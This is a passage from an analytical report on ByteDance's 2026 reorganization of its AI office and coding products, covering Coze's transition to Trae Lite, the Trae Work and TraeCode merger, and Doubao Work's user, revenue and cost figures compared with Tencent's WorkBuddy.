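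The price change doesn't rule out a technical cause, though. ByteDance may have raised the minimum bill because small customers were costing more than they paid, and some of those customers may have been leaving for general assistants. The added features had little to do with the canvas. By July, Coze was selling its business plans largely on teamwork with agents, close to what Doubao Work would offer a few weeks later.

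The most likely explanation combines better models with the merger. Better models led Coze's developers away from the canvas and toward an assistant that takes requests, as happened in ByteDance's other teams. Coze and Doubao Work became so similar that one company had little reason to sell both to the same customers. Better models can explain that similarity, but not why Doubao Work survived. The merger gave one manager the authority to choose between the two products, and Coze's small sales made the choice easier.

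ByteDance's promised replacement plans should provide further evidence. If they include a workflow canvas or a way to keep existing workflows running, ByteDance thinks companies still need fixed steps and mainly wanted to stop selling them under the Coze name. If companies get only an agent that takes requests, the technical explanation will look stronger.

### Tencent's Yuanqi and the July removals

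Tencent closed a similar product, Yuanqi, in the same weeks. Yuanqi launched in May 2024 and let people without programming skills build agents and publish them, for instance to answer messages sent to a company's WeChat account. Yang Liang (2026) reports in *腾讯元器将于 11 月 9 日停止服务* that Tencent announced the closure on October 8 and gave "business adjustment" as the reason. Tencent stopped accepting new agents on October 29, the day of Coze's notice, and shut the platform on November 9. Agents already published elsewhere also stopped answering.

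Tencent gave its users about a month, compared with the 14 months ByteDance gave for Coze's current plans. But from the day of the announcement, Tencent offered a tool for exporting agents' settings, workflows and chats. According to Yang Liang's *腾讯元器停止服务，明年 1 月起不再受理数据导出申请* (2026), users can request exports until January 9, 2027, after which Tencent will delete their data except for records it must keep by law. Customers with unused resource packs can apply for refunds.

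Tencent directed users to its Agent Development Platform (ADP). Even with the export tool, they had to rewrite their instructions, set up custom tools again and reconnect their WeChat accounts, according to ifeng Tech. Coze's customers could face similar work. They have more time to do it than Tencent's users had, but have received less information so far.

Two companies closing such similar products suggests a common cause, and a good candidate is that agents have become easier to use. A Baidu employee described a related change to Jiemian, saying that the company's no-code application builder, Miaoda, would continue as a skill inside its office agent. According to Tech商业, OpenAI had also announced that it would end its visual Agent Builder, not long after launching it.

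But Tencent kept ADP, which is also a platform for building agents. A Tencent Cloud vice president, Wu Yunsheng, had described Yuanqi as the product for individuals and light development and ADP as the one for companies. Tencent's decision therefore supports a limited version of the technical argument, in which general agents replace simple builders but companies with harder problems keep using specialized platforms. Dify, which sells an open-source agent platform that customers run themselves, raised $30 million in 2026, so at least some investors expect demand for specialized platforms to last.

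Tencent is also closing QClaw, its remote-control agent, on December 24, and letting users move their settings and memories to WorkBuddy. QClaw is the kind of agent that supposedly makes workflow builders obsolete, but in 2026 these companies were reducing the number of separate AI products they sold, whether or not the products relied on fixed steps.

An earlier set of closures had a different cause. On July 4, 2026, Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced that users would no longer be able to create their own agents in the apps. Existing agents stopped working on July 15. TechNode's *ByteDance’s Doubao and Alibaba’s Qwen to shut down AI agent features* (2026) reports that users could view their agents' settings and chat histories until October 15, and that the companies advised them to save anything important as text or screenshots.

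China's interim rules on human-like AI services also took effect on July 15. ifeng Tech writes that the rules covered emotional dependence on AI for the first time and defined it vaguely, so the platforms preferred to drop the feature. Tencent had removed Yuanbao's version on June 30. Users can build companions as easily as recipe assistants, and checking every agent against a vague rule would be expensive.

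The timing makes regulation by far the most likely explanation for the July removals. Lists of discontinued AI products that group those removals with Coze and Yuanqi, such as ifeng Tech's, make the technical trend look stronger than it was.

### Whether ByteDance kept its August promise

The notice about Coze's business plans came 66 days after ByteDance's assurance that the merger would not affect existing users' "rights and interests". If that phrase means only that users get what they paid for, ByteDance has mostly kept its word. Customers on current plans can use them until their contracts end, and those on old plans will get refunds for the time they lose.

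If the promise is read more broadly, to mean that people could go on using Coze much as before, ByteDance broke it for its business customers. A company that relied on the promise and built an important workflow in September learned in October that it would have to replace that workflow by the end of 2027 at the latest. The company had fourteen months' notice of the closure, which is generous by the standard of Yuanqi.

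The unsettled exports matter on either reading, because a customer's workflows are as much a part of the customer's work as of Coze's service. ByteDance has time to fix this for companies on the current plans. Customers on the old plans are worse off. They had 57 days of service left when the Coze team repeated on November 4 that details would follow, and a refund won't pay for rebuilding what they made.

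## Whether the merger ended the overlap: Trae since August

ByteDance removed some duplicated work by deciding to end Coze's business plans, since Doubao Work served many of the same customers. Trae is a better test of whether the merger ended the overlap in general, because the August plan split Trae between office work and programming. If ByteDance had followed that plan exactly, it would now have one obvious product for making slides and another for writing code.

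In October, however, ByteDance merged Trae Work with Trae's own editor, and in December it announced that Coze would join Trae too.

| Product | Plan reported on August 24 | Position on December 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trae Work | Combine with Doubao's office features | Merged with the code editor into one Trae app on October 9 |
| Trae IDE (later TraeCode) | Continue as a coding product under the Doubao brand | Now the IDE mode of that app, still under the Trae name |
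| Coze | Combine with Doubao's office features | Business plans end by December 31, 2027; the Chinese site and apps become "Trae Lite" on December 11 |

Reports of these changes don't mention the command-line tool, so it presumably continues as before.

### Trae Work and TraeCode become one app

On October 9, 2026, Trae announced that Trae Work and TraeCode would merge immediately into a single app called Trae. TechNode's *ByteDance merges TraeWork and TraeCode into unified TRAE platform* (2026) describes two modes, an agent mode for handing over tasks and following them across several projects, and an IDE mode for detailed coding and debugging. The app works on computers, on the web and on phones, so a user can start a task on a computer and add instructions from a phone.

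Much of Trae Work survived the merger. According to ifeng Tech's *字节TraeWork与TraeCode合并，打造全链路开发平台* (2026), the new app includes scheduled tasks, a template library, a personal assistant and a page called "My outputs". That page collects slides, Word documents, images and videos as well as code changes and web pages.

Two Chinese publications tried the app that month and reached nearly opposite conclusions about ByteDance's intentions. Photon Planet's *新版TRAE实测* (2026) argues that ByteDance was finishing what it had started in August. As long as Trae had one app for office work and another for code, customers would see it as both an office assistant and a programming tool. By merging the two apps, ByteDance could keep Trae Work's development features in Trae, return its office features to Doubao, and stop Trae from competing for general office work.

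New Position (新立场), whose review DoNews republished, thinks ByteDance simplified its organization while Trae's developers added to their product. The October version of Trae could still write documents, prepare reports and process data, and it displayed its agent-management screen prominently, although outsiders had reason after August to expect office work to move steadily to Doubao Work.

New Position's account fits the features better. Photon Planet's own trial also counts against its argument that Trae gave up office work, because the testers used Trae to compile a daily news briefing and described this kind of automation as inherited from Trae Work.

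Photon Planet's account of what Trae wanted to be known for is better supported. The announcement called the new app a "full-chain development platform" and gave building a website as an example. But the wording was broad enough to include almost anyone. As quoted in Tencent News' *字节TRAE原负责人石扬离职* (2026), Trae wanted to keep serving developers and also serve more people who hoped to create things with AI.

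### One project in the new app

Photon Planet's testers asked Trae to build a browser-based bookkeeping app. They chose it over Trae's own example, an event sign-up site, because a bookkeeping app also needs charts and would reveal more about the quality of the code.

The testers typed their requirements in Agent mode. The app needed a form for entering transactions, a list of them, monthly totals for income and spending, and a pie chart of spending by category. It also had to store its data on the user's computer, let the user delete records, and come with a written guide. Trae divided the job into two steps, first setting up the project's structure and then building the form. It showed its debugging and testing on screen as it went, and after 20 minutes the testers had a working app.

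The testers then clicked a button marked "IDE" in the top right corner and could read and edit the code Trae had just written. One text box had overlapping words. A fault like this is annoying to describe in writing, and an agent that misunderstands the description may change something next to it. So they clicked on the box and typed what they wanted changed. Trae corrected it on the first attempt and changed nothing else.

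For a company project, the same chain can start and end in Feishu. According to New Position's summary of Trae's documentation, Trae can, with a developer's permission, read a requirements document in Feishu, generate the code and test cases, and write a progress report back to Feishu. The developer still has to judge whether the tests cover the requirements, because an agent that misreads a requirement can write a faulty program and a test that the program passes.

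Most of these abilities date back to SOLO mode. The switch between the two modes is new, and Photon Planet found that it saved time. One possible reason, according to New Position, is that with two apps, the requirements could be in one, the code in the other and the test results in an old chat, so a developer returning to a project first had to work out how far it had got.

The news briefing was less successful. The testers asked for a summary of the past day's AI news at seven every weekday morning, with headlines and links to the sources, then started one run by hand. The stories were relevant but mostly foreign, probably because the testers hadn't asked for Chinese sources. They also worried that some details might be invented. The task is almost the same as the battery briefing that an analyst could build on Coze's canvas. Writing the request takes a minute, compared with an hour or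 so to arrange the steps in Coze, but there is no separate search step to open when the selection looks wrong.

### Two ways out of Trae Work

Trae said it would close the standalone Trae Work service on October 23, 14 days after announcing the merger. Yuanqi's users and Coze's business customers got much longer. Some people had less than two weeks to try the new app before the old one closed, because ByteDance was still testing it and releasing it in batches on October 10.

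The short notice mattered less than it would have for Coze's users, because Trae Work's users could move to a product that did most of the same things.

**Upgrading to the new Trae.** Trae Work prompted users to install the new version and transfer their data, while the upgrade started automatically for TraeCode users. ifeng Tech reports that chats, account data and credits would move to the new version, and TechNode reports that data stored on the user's computer would too.

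In mid-October, Doubao Work added a feature called "data import and sync". According to Yangtse Evening Post's *换 AI 工具无需从零搭建* (2026), it could copy a user's standing instructions, skills, connectors, work memory, projects and past conversations from Trae Work. The user could then continue an old conversation in Doubao Work with its context intact. Data from some source tools could also be synced automatically.

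A sales manager with a year of quarterly presentations ahead of her could reasonably have chosen either Trae or Doubao Work. The new Trae kept her credits, but the published description of Doubao Work's import doesn't mention credits. Doubao Work would probably have suited her better if her colleagues kept their figures in Feishu, though Trae could read Feishu documents too. If she had started most of her tasks on the web or on her phone, she needed to check what Doubao Work's import would find, because it copied data stored locally.

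The import feature suggests that ByteDance had not fully combined the two products. It worked with ChatGPT and Claude Code as well as Trae Work, so Doubao Work's developers had built a general tool for attracting users from other products and included Trae Work among them. Under the August plan, Trae Work's users might have expected their work to be in Doubao Work already, without having to import it. ByteDance did let them choose, and those who upgraded to Trae kept the service they had paid for in a slightly different form. On either reading of its August promise about users' rights, ByteDance treated Trae Work's users better than it treated Coze's business customers.

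### The planned shared login

ByteDance may also have moved Trae's accounts to a login shared with Doubao and Feishu. DoNews' *TRAE账号将于11月18日自动升级为豆包飞书账号* (2026), published on November 6, says the change would begin on November 18 and apply to every Trae user. People would sign in with their existing phone number and automatically get a Doubao-Feishu account if they didn't have one. Those who had used a different number for Trae could change it. Users would keep their code, projects, history and paid memberships, and could use the same account for other products, such as ByteDance's PICO headsets.

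An AI model wrote that news item, and DoNews labels it as automatically generated and for reference only. No notice from Trae or later news report has corroborated it, so it is uncertain whether the change happened, and the date and details are uncertain too.

The plan is believable. In June, Bianews reported on screenshots of a test in which people could sign in to Feishu with a Doubao account, though most Feishu functions didn't yet work for them. Extending that system to Trae would have been a natural next step after the merger. The Coze announcement of December 4 still refers to a "TRAE account", which users can choose to link. That is weak evidence against a complete switch, since Trae could have changed the system behind its login and kept the name.

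A shared login would save users from remembering another account and help ByteDance recognize the same customer in each app, but it wouldn't merge the products. Whether a project begun in Doubao Work opens in Trae depends on how the two apps store tasks, files and permissions.

### Doubao Work and Trae on the same task

New Position gave both products the same small job in October, with identical material and instructions. It supplied 12 invented pieces of employee feedback and asked for an offline dashboard to manage them, notes for a review meeting and a record of acceptance checks. Each product ran in its default mode.

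In the second round, New Position asked both products to change what they had made. They had to close old feedback items, add new ones, add a filter for overdue items, and make status changes persist after a page refresh.

| | Doubao Work | Trae |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 3 min 45 s | 19 min 25 s |
| Second round | 4 min | 18 min 5 s |
| Total | 7 min 45 s | 37 min 30 s |
| Tested its work in a browser | No | Yes |

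Doubao Work was nearly five times as fast as Trae overall, and both dashboards passed independent checks in both rounds. Trae tested its dashboard in a browser, found that it had failed to mark an item as overdue, and fixed the mistake. Doubao Work delivered its dashboard without a browser test, and the later checks found that the requested functions worked.

A manager who needs the dashboard for a meeting in half an hour has an easy choice. New Position concludes that a professional development environment had no irreplaceable advantage for a tool this small. Trae's time was probably not a one-off, because it also took about 20 minutes to build Photon Planet's bookkeeping app.

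The test is much weaker evidence about which product is more reliable. Suppose an agent that doesn't test its work leaves a fault in 5% of rounds (an invented figure). About 90% of the time, it would finish two rounds without a fault, so a test like New Position's would usually miss the problem. Over 50 rounds of changes, which a busy internal tool could easily need in a year, the chance of at least one fault would be about 92%. Trae's testing might be worth the extra time in that case, or Doubao Work might make so few mistakes that it isn't, but two rounds are too few to tell.

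New Position tested both products in their default modes, so its results show what a new user would get rather than how thoroughly each can check its work. Doubao Work, for example, has had a "goal mode" since September 23, in which the user sets acceptance criteria and the agent checks its result against them before delivering it. New Position also doesn't report how much of Trae's time was spent on testing. Even if testing took ten minutes of the first round, Trae took more than twice as long as Doubao Work on everything else.

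Finally, the dashboard had no connection to a real business system and no user accounts. If the dashboard had these, a code editor or access to a company's permissions would start to matter.

### Reasons to keep both

New Position, though doubtful about Trae's role, explains well why ByteDance might want two products. Suppose the company in its example decides to use the feedback dashboard every day. New feedback then has to appear automatically, and when an administrator closes an item, everyone else's page should update too. Six months later, the personnel department wants statistics by office, and the dashboard has become software that somebody must maintain.

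At this point, a developer could use Trae's editor to find the line that broke the overdue filter, change it and run the tests, leaving the rest of the program as it was. An agent can do much of this too, but a company that depends on the dashboard will probably want someone to be able to inspect the code.

Doubao Work's main advantage is its connection to Feishu's accounts and permissions. Feedback, for example, may be split between a Feishu spreadsheet and group chats, and only certain managers may be allowed to read complaints about pay. An agent that works within each employee's existing permissions doesn't need new access rules, and employees don't have to upload the files or explain the background every time.

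ByteDance also has a commercial reason for a separate coding brand. *ByteDance takes direct aim at Claude Code and Codex at SuperAI Singapore* (Chen, 2026) reports that in June a manager at BytePlus, ByteDance's business technology arm abroad, named Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools as Trae's competitors. Programmers compare coding tools with each other, and they would be less likely to notice a feature inside a general office assistant.

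These arguments support keeping an editor and an office agent, but not a second office agent inside the editor, which accounts for most of the remaining duplication.

### What they still duplicate

Trae and Doubao Work can both write documents, make slides, analyze data, build simple web apps and divide a task among several agents. They have become more alike since August. Doubao Work can now handle more development tasks, and Trae can now read and change Feishu documents and tables with the user's permission.

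Trae's developers continued in this direction on November 30, when they began rolling out version 2.0 of Trae Bao (TRAE宝), an assistant for developers. According to Kuai Keji's *字节跳动TRAE宝2.0发布！开发者AI个人助理* (2026), it now has its own computer in the cloud, so developers can give it a task, turn off their office computer and check the results by phone. It can also repeat tasks daily or weekly and report back without being asked. Tasks that need files or programs on a developer's own computer still require that computer to be on.

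The official purpose is software development, but a cloud computer, a phone app and a timetable aren't specific to programming. Doubao had added a cloud computer and remote control in August, so two teams under the same manager were still building similar features three months after the merger. The teams may share code, which would make the duplication less expensive for ByteDance than it appears, but the company hasn't said so.

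Passing work between the apps is the main benefit that would justify having two connected products, and customers don't yet get it. For example, an operations manager might settle the requirements for a booking system in Doubao Work, a developer build it in Trae, and the manager's colleagues approve it in Feishu. Doubao Work and Trae can both open the same Feishu document, but New Position found no public evidence that they fully share task progress, conversation history and project files, so the developer may have to explain the job to Trae again.

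Trae's own office assistant had similar gaps in October. If someone gave it instructions through two messaging apps, it didn't combine the conversations. In a group chat, only the person who created the assistant could give it work, and everyone else could only read the record.

The merger of Trae's apps also made the product slightly worse for some of its longest-standing users. After the October holiday, a developer who had always used the editor found that Trae now opened in Agent mode. To continue writing code, he had to switch to IDE mode and select his project again. He couldn't find a clear setting to change this, and the program's icon stayed in the system tray after he closed the window. He asked on Trae's official forum for an option for people who only wanted the editor.

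His experience is consistent with Photon Planet's smooth switch between modes, because its testers had just created a project in Agent mode and then took it into the editor, as Trae's designers intended, while he wanted to skip Agent mode altogether. One forum post can't show how many people shared his complaint, but he belongs to the group that the August plan seemed to protect most clearly. Releasebot's *TRAE Release Notes* (2026) records an October 20 update that improved the settings and fixed several problems with the Agent window's layout and workflow, so the developers were at least working on that part of the app.

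### Coze becomes Trae Lite

On December 4, Coze announced that its Chinese website, desktop program and phone app would become "Trae Lite" (TRAE 轻量版) on December 11. This was the clearest departure from the August plan, because ByteDance was bringing Coze into Trae's range of products instead of combining it with Doubao's office features.

IT Home's *字节“扣子”品牌12月11日起将升级为TRAE轻量版* (2026) gives the terms of Coze's change to Trae Lite on December 11. Users keep their existing features, benefits and workspace data. The four paid personal plans get new names, and people who keep renewing an eligible old plan keep their agreed price. Trae Lite users can choose to link a Trae account. They can then use the credits from both accounts in either product, and a paid membership in one also counts in the other. A user with two memberships gets the features of the higher one.

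Coze's old web addresses will redirect to the new ones until January 7, 2027, and then stop working. The addresses of customers' deployed services and of Coze's APIs don't change this time, so the retailer whose order system sends complaints to a Coze workflow shouldn't have to reconnect anything in December. But the new name doesn't extend the business plans, and IT Home reports no change to their closing dates.

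This is good news for individual users, who could not tell in October whether ByteDance would close their plans next. It also makes the product range somewhat clearer. Coze had already moved closer to Trae when it turned to AI-written applications. One could now describe the range as Trae for making software and Doubao Work for all other office work, with Trae Lite for people who want to make something simple.

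But Coze is also an office assistant, and Jiemian's reporters could hardly tell it from Doubao Work in November. If that was still true in December, ByteDance was about to put the Trae name on a product very similar to Doubao Work, two months after merging Trae Work into an app that could also do office tasks. Pooled credits make the two Trae products cheaper to use together and give subscribers less reason to care which one they open, but they don't make it easier to choose between Trae and Doubao Work.

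ByteDance has thus reduced the number of brands more than the number of ways to get the same slides. This is some progress, because fewer brands need less advertising and could share more of their technology. But one would expect more if the merger's main purpose had been to end duplicated work, especially since Zhao Qi was in charge of all these products from August and had the authority to go further.

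### Shi Yang's departure

On the day of the October merger, reports emerged that Shi Yang, who had led Trae, had left ByteDance. Tencent News, citing people familiar with the matter, wrote that he had left before the National Day holiday at the start of October. He reportedly planned to start an AI office company with Fu Yue, who had recently stepped down as ByteDance's head of AI data and security. The new company had already completed its first funding round at a valuation of about $200 million.

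DoNews carried the same story that afternoon but credited a WeChat post, so the two reports may well have a common source. Photon Planet has better evidence of the departure. It reported that Shi Yang's own online profile gave September 2026 as the end of his job at ByteDance and listed a new project in "stealth mode" that began the same month. The profile doesn't confirm the valuation or Fu's part in the company.

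Shi Yang's departure could be read as a protest against the merger. He had overseen Trae's change from a plugin to an AI editor before ByteDance put his team under Doubao and planned to have another product take over Trae Work's area. He left within about five weeks and chose to start a company in AI office work.

The timing makes this less convincing. According to Tencent News, investors had heard more than two months before October 9 that he would leave, so by early August at the latest. ByteDance moved the Trae team on August 24. The two could still be connected, because a senior manager could have known about the plan weeks before his staff did, and ByteDance had already split Feishu on July 30. But the fact that the merger became public before the resignation is weak evidence that the merger caused it.

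Shi Yang's career suggests another explanation for his departure. In 2016 he founded Yufu Technology, which managed employee logins for businesses, and Tencent reportedly bought it in early 2021. He joined ByteDance in 2024 after working at Tencent. Having already built and sold one business software company, he might well have wanted to start another in 2026, when investors were eager to fund AI for offices. His plans to leave may also have contributed to the reorganization, since it is easier to reorganize a team whose leader is about to go. No public statement from Shi Yang or ByteDance supports one of these explanations over the others.

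### The international version

ByteDance made most of these changes to Trae's Chinese edition. TechNode took the migration details from a page on Trae's Chinese documentation site, and the December announcement lists only Chinese web addresses. Neither source gives a date for closing Trae Work abroad, where Trae had offered it as a test version.

There is little evidence on whether the overseas editor got the new design. Releasebot lists an October 20 update for both an "IDE" and an "Agent Window", which match the two modes of the merged app, but it doesn't identify the edition. Its August notes, in *TRAE Updates & Release Notes*, may describe the Chinese app, because they mention Feishu documents and ByteDance sells Feishu as Lark abroad.

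The international version had problems of its own before the merger. In November 2025, Trae told overseas users it would no longer offer Anthropic's Claude models. gmt8press' *Byte and Tencent's AI programming tools have both removed the Claude model* (2025) suggests Anthropic's stricter terms of service as a possible reason. Trae still offered other leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Photon Planet thinks the loss of Claude damaged users' trust in Trae's technology.

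On August 1, 2026, a customer who had paid for a year of Trae Pro published a complaint titled *Trae International Won't Update Its Models* (Bai, 2026). It cites forum and GitHub threads about outdated models, recurring bugs and unanswered refund requests. One subscriber's complaint is weak evidence about customers in general, and this one appeared on a developer site run by Tencent, a competitor, though Tencent doesn't necessarily choose what its users post there. The merger can't have caused these problems, because the complaint was published more than three weeks earlier.

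An overseas Trae Work user in December 2026 would therefore be unwise to rely on the Chinese timetable, since the October 23 closure may never have applied abroad. Doubao Work is probably not a practical place to move projects, because ByteDance launched it for the Chinese market. The safest course is to keep copies of important files outside Trae until ByteDance publishes terms for the international edition.

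## Whether the new product is succeeding: Doubao Work since launch

Doubao Work has grown quickly in China. On November 18, 2026, twelve weeks after the launch, ByteDance announced that the product had more than 8 million daily users and more than 2 billion yuan (about $300 million) in annual recurring revenue from business customers. It is much less clear how much the Trae and Coze teams contributed, because Doubao Work also benefited from Feishu's customers, Doubao's large audience and a good deal of free use.

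### How Doubao Work handles a task

DoNews' launch article describes the main functions. Suppose a purchasing manager wants to compare quotes from three packaging suppliers:

1. She states the goal, and the agent divides it into smaller jobs, such as collecting the quotes, putting them on the same basis and writing a recommendation.
2. It gathers the material, using whichever skills and connectors it needs. If one supplier lists its prices only on a website, the agent can operate her browser, with her permission, and copy them.
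3. It makes a spreadsheet and a short memo. For a long job, it can use a cloud computer and keep working after she turns hers off.
4. She checks the files. If the delivery costs look wrong, she can select that column and ask for a change to it alone, which takes less time and computing than making the whole table again.

For larger jobs, she can put together a team of specialized agents, with one analyzing data, say, and another designing the report.

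On September 23, Doubao's developers added goal mode, a "plan" mode and a task queue to the desktop version, Jiemian reported. In goal mode, a user might require every price in a table to include tax, and the agent would check this before delivering the table. A plan mode usually lets the user approve the steps before the agent starts, as Coze's assistant did in 2025. That helps most when a mistake, such as emailing the wrong supplier, would be hard to undo.

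### What access to Feishu adds

If the manager signs in with a Feishu account, the agent can use the chats, documents, meeting notes and calendar entries she is allowed to open. By September, the two products shared one account system, according to Caixin's *飞书上半年ARR增速创新高 字节跳动加大投资企业市场* (2026).

She then doesn't have to explain that her company stopped using one of the suppliers last year because of late deliveries. If the agent searches the right group chat, it can find this and mention it in the memo. A junior colleague who makes the same request might get a memo without the contract prices, which only managers may see. The agent can save either memo in Feishu, where it becomes material for later tasks.

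Feishu 8.0, released on September 15, also gave Doubao Work its own identity within a company. Jiemian reports that employees can add it to group chats and meetings, and that it can follow up on work unprompted. Employees can reuse skills that a colleague has taught it, and managers can review its actions and costs. A careful company would want to know whose permissions apply when the agent answers in a group chat where some members may not be allowed to see the files it used.

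Jiemian argues that a company can buy a model and quickly build an agent, but that another system can't easily copy the knowledge and working relationships the company has built up over years. This seems mostly right for companies that already keep their work in Feishu. Doubao Work is probably easier to set up there than other agents, but its advantage is limited because Feishu 8.0 also lets other developers' agents use a company's documents.

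### Which functions came from Trae or Coze

In the announcements reported by the Chinese press, ByteDance didn't credit any of Doubao Work's functions to Trae or Coze. The clearest documented link is the October import tool, which is evidence that Doubao Work's developers wanted Trae Work's users, but not that they had adopted its technology.

Some of Doubao Work's functions resemble Trae's. Trae's SOLO mode let users click on one part of a page and change only that, and Trae Work let them choose among several companies' models. But other agents have similar functions, and some of Doubao Work's appeared too early to have come from the merger. Selective editing was in its first version, and DoNews reported that skills, connectors and teams of agents were available in Doubao's desktop version on August 21, three days before the news about Trae and Coze.

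Some people from the Trae and Coze teams probably helped build the functions that Doubao Work added later, since ByteDance moved both teams to improve its work products, but there is no public record of who built what. These functions include the goal and plan modes, the choice of outside models, and a "workbench" that ifeng Tech dates to November, with tools for 21 professional fields, including finance, medicine and education.

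### The November 18 figures

ByteDance published its two figures on a poster at 7:57 p.m., three minutes before Tencent's earnings call, according to *腾讯不能只有WorkBuddy* (NoNoise, 2026). NoNoise sees this as an attempt to upstage Tencent, which had not yet disclosed WorkBuddy's revenue. Tencent had already published its daily user figure that afternoon and gave the revenue during the call.

| | Doubao Work | WorkBuddy |
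|---|---|---|
| Daily users | Over 8 million | Over 10 million |
| Yearly revenue rate | Over 2 billion yuan (about $300 million) | Over $500 million (about 3.4 billion yuan) |
| Customers included | Businesses only | Not broken down |
| Method | Not stated | Last seven days, annualized |

Doubao Work therefore had about four-fifths as many daily users as WorkBuddy, which had been available on desktop computers for five months longer. It had about 4% as many as the Doubao app, which had about 200 million. That is a reasonable result, since far more people want to chat with an AI than to give it office tasks. But ByteDance didn't say what counts as using Doubao Work, or whether 8 million was an average or a peak.

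Tencent gave more detail about use. WorkBuddy processes over 100 trillion tokens a day, or around 10 million for each daily user, which means many people must be giving it long tasks. In an Analysys survey of 1,200 office-agent users, cited by Yicai, 55% had used WorkBuddy in the past three months. Qwen Office and Doubao Work came next.

### What the 2 billion yuan includes

ByteDance's poster did not define the revenue figure, and Lv Qian (2026) reported it without a definition in *豆包工作日活突破800万，企业客户ARR突破20亿元*. The figure covers only business customers, so individual subscriptions should be additional revenue. The main uncertainty is how ByteDance counts companies that were already paying for Feishu.

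Suppose a firm pays 500,000 yuan a year for Feishu's office software and another 100,000 for AI functions (both amounts are invented):

- If ByteDance counts only payments for Doubao Work, the firm adds 100,000 yuan to the total.
- If it counts the whole of any Feishu contract that includes Doubao Work, the firm adds 600,000 yuan, most of it for chat and documents.
- If the firm was already buying those AI functions before August and ByteDance moved it to Doubao Work, even the narrow count adds 100,000 yuan without any new revenue.

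Yicai reports that Feishu's annual recurring revenue was over 3 billion yuan in 2025. If all of Doubao Work's 2 billion yuan were new, ByteDance would have added about two-thirds of that amount in twelve weeks. It seems more likely that much of the money came from companies already using Feishu, though such growth is possible in a market expanding this fast. Yicai also credits Feishu's customers with helping Doubao Work reach 2 billion yuan, but doesn't establish whether their older contracts count toward it.

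ByteDance also uses the term "annual recurring revenue" rather loosely. The $4 billion it announced for its language-model business in July was based on average consumption that month, according to *年化收入超30亿的飞书，成了豆包和火山的“小弟”* (Ding Yu, 2026). If ByteDance used the same method for Doubao Work, one busy month could raise the figure without any new contracts, because many customers for such tools pay partly by use. About half of the companies that pay for AI office tools combine a basic subscription with charges for extra use, according to a white paper by the research firm iiMedia, cited by Yicai.

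Tencent's method is clearer, but Yicai notes that companies normally base such estimates on at least a month of revenue. WorkBuddy's revenue over the seven days was about $9.6 million. That week is unlikely to have been an outlier, because third-quarter revenue was more than five times the second quarter's, according to TMTPost's *腾讯：WorkBuddy近七天年化收入超5亿美元，三季度收入是第二季度的5倍以上*.

The published totals don't show whether Doubao Work or WorkBuddy makes more money from its users. Doubao Work's business revenue is about 250 yuan a year per daily user, while WorkBuddy's total revenue is about 335 yuan. To match that, Doubao Work would need roughly another 700 million yuan a year from individuals, equivalent to more than 800,000 people on the 68-yuan-a-month standard plan. Caixin judged Doubao Work better at making money, but may have used figures that ByteDance hasn't published or a different measure.

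None of these figures measures profit. Ding, citing Caijing, reports that Feishu was still losing money after computing and marketing costs, even though its recurring revenue had more than doubled in a year.

### Credits, discounts and free use

Users pay for tasks in Doubao Work with credits. Since November 12, the model selection page has shown a credit multiplier for each model. A task that uses 100 credits at a multiplier of 1 would use one credit at 0.01.

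ByteDance introduced two limited-time discounts on the same day, National Business Daily reported. One reduces the credits that some models use at set times on workdays and holidays, and the other lowers the multipliers for two light models, ByteDance's own Doubao 2.1 Lite and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. By November 23, both multipliers were down to 0.01, according to TMTPost.

People could already do a lot without paying. DoNews lists several offers:

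- Eligible new users get a 30-day trial membership.
- Simple conversations and small tasks cost no credits.
- Users who check in get 200 credits a day, and twice as many on Mondays. Thirty check-ins bring in 8,800 credits, close to a month's allowance on the standard plan. (The daily amounts add up to only 6,800 or 7,000, so there is presumably a bonus as well.)

A user who checks in every day therefore gets nearly as many credits as a standard subscriber. This weakens the reason to subscribe and may also inflate the number of daily users. If ByteDance counts everyone who opens the app, that number includes people who collect 200 credits and close it without using the agent.

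The trial could also account for a good part of the growth. If Doubao Work had gained users at a steady rate and kept them all, about 35% of its users on November 18 would have joined within the previous 30 days and could still have been on a trial. The true share could be higher or lower, depending on how many people joined late and how many left. ByteDance hasn't published how many people continue after their trial ends, which is the most important figure here.

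The November discounts can't explain much of the growth, because ByteDance announced them only six days before the user figure came out. Free use explains the 8 million users much better than the 2 billion yuan, since free tasks bring in no revenue. It may still have helped revenue indirectly, if employees tried the product for free and then persuaded their companies to buy it.

### The 50-task cost test

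ByteDance's claim that Doubao Work is cheap relies largely on a test of 50 office tasks, including investment research, marketing, documents, slides, data processing and building applications. DoNews published the results in its company news section on November 24.

| Model used in Doubao Work | Average cost per task | Cost compared with similar agents |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.065 yuan | About 10% |
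| GLM 5.3 | 3.134 yuan | 50% to 70% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3.990 yuan | 50% to 70% |

DoNews names neither the tester nor the competing products, so it is best to treat these numbers as promotional claims.

With DeepSeek's model, more than 88% of the tests were free. If the average includes the free tasks, all 50 cost about 3.25 yuan in total. The widely repeated claim that over 80% of everyday office tasks are free seems to come from this result, which applies to a very cheap model during a temporary promotion. Someone who prefers Kimi would pay about 60 times as much per task on average, and a standard subscriber's 68 yuan a month would cover about 17 tasks with Kimi.

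DoNews attributes differences in cost between agents partly to the "harness", the software around the model that selects what to send it at each step. An agent may call a model dozens of times during one task. If the harness keeps the early part of each request unchanged, the system can reuse its earlier processing of that text, which costs less than repeating it. A good harness also prevents unnecessarily long answers and reasoning.

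The GLM and Kimi results are better evidence of a good harness than the DeepSeek result, because DeepSeek's multiplier of 0.01 makes a task cheap even if the agent works wastefully. But ByteDance may also take a smaller profit margin than its competitors, which would produce the same savings for users. The published results cover only cost. A 3-yuan spreadsheet with a wrong total could easily end up costing more than a correct 6-yuan one if somebody has to spend half an hour finding the error.

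### Outside models and Liang's argument

In September, Liang Rubo argued that companies had to integrate agents, models and work environments closely. On October 29, ByteDance gave Doubao Work's business customers pay-per-use access to models from three Chinese competitors: Moonshot's Kimi, Zhipu's GLM, and DeepSeek. It opened outside models to other users on November 12. *豆包工作上线三个月DAU破800万，企业ARR突破20亿元* (Li Yutong, 2026) lists the outside models alongside ByteDance's own Doubao 2.1 Lite and Pro.

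ByteDance evidently thought outside models were good enough to offer to paying customers, and it gave one of them the same very low multiplier as its own light model. This is fairly strong evidence that an office agent can work well even if one company doesn't make every part of it.

A weaker version of Liang's argument still holds. ByteDance controls the harness and Feishu, and its developers can adapt their own models to both in ways they can't adapt Kimi. Customers may also have wanted outside models for reasons unrelated to quality, such as avoiding dependence on one supplier.

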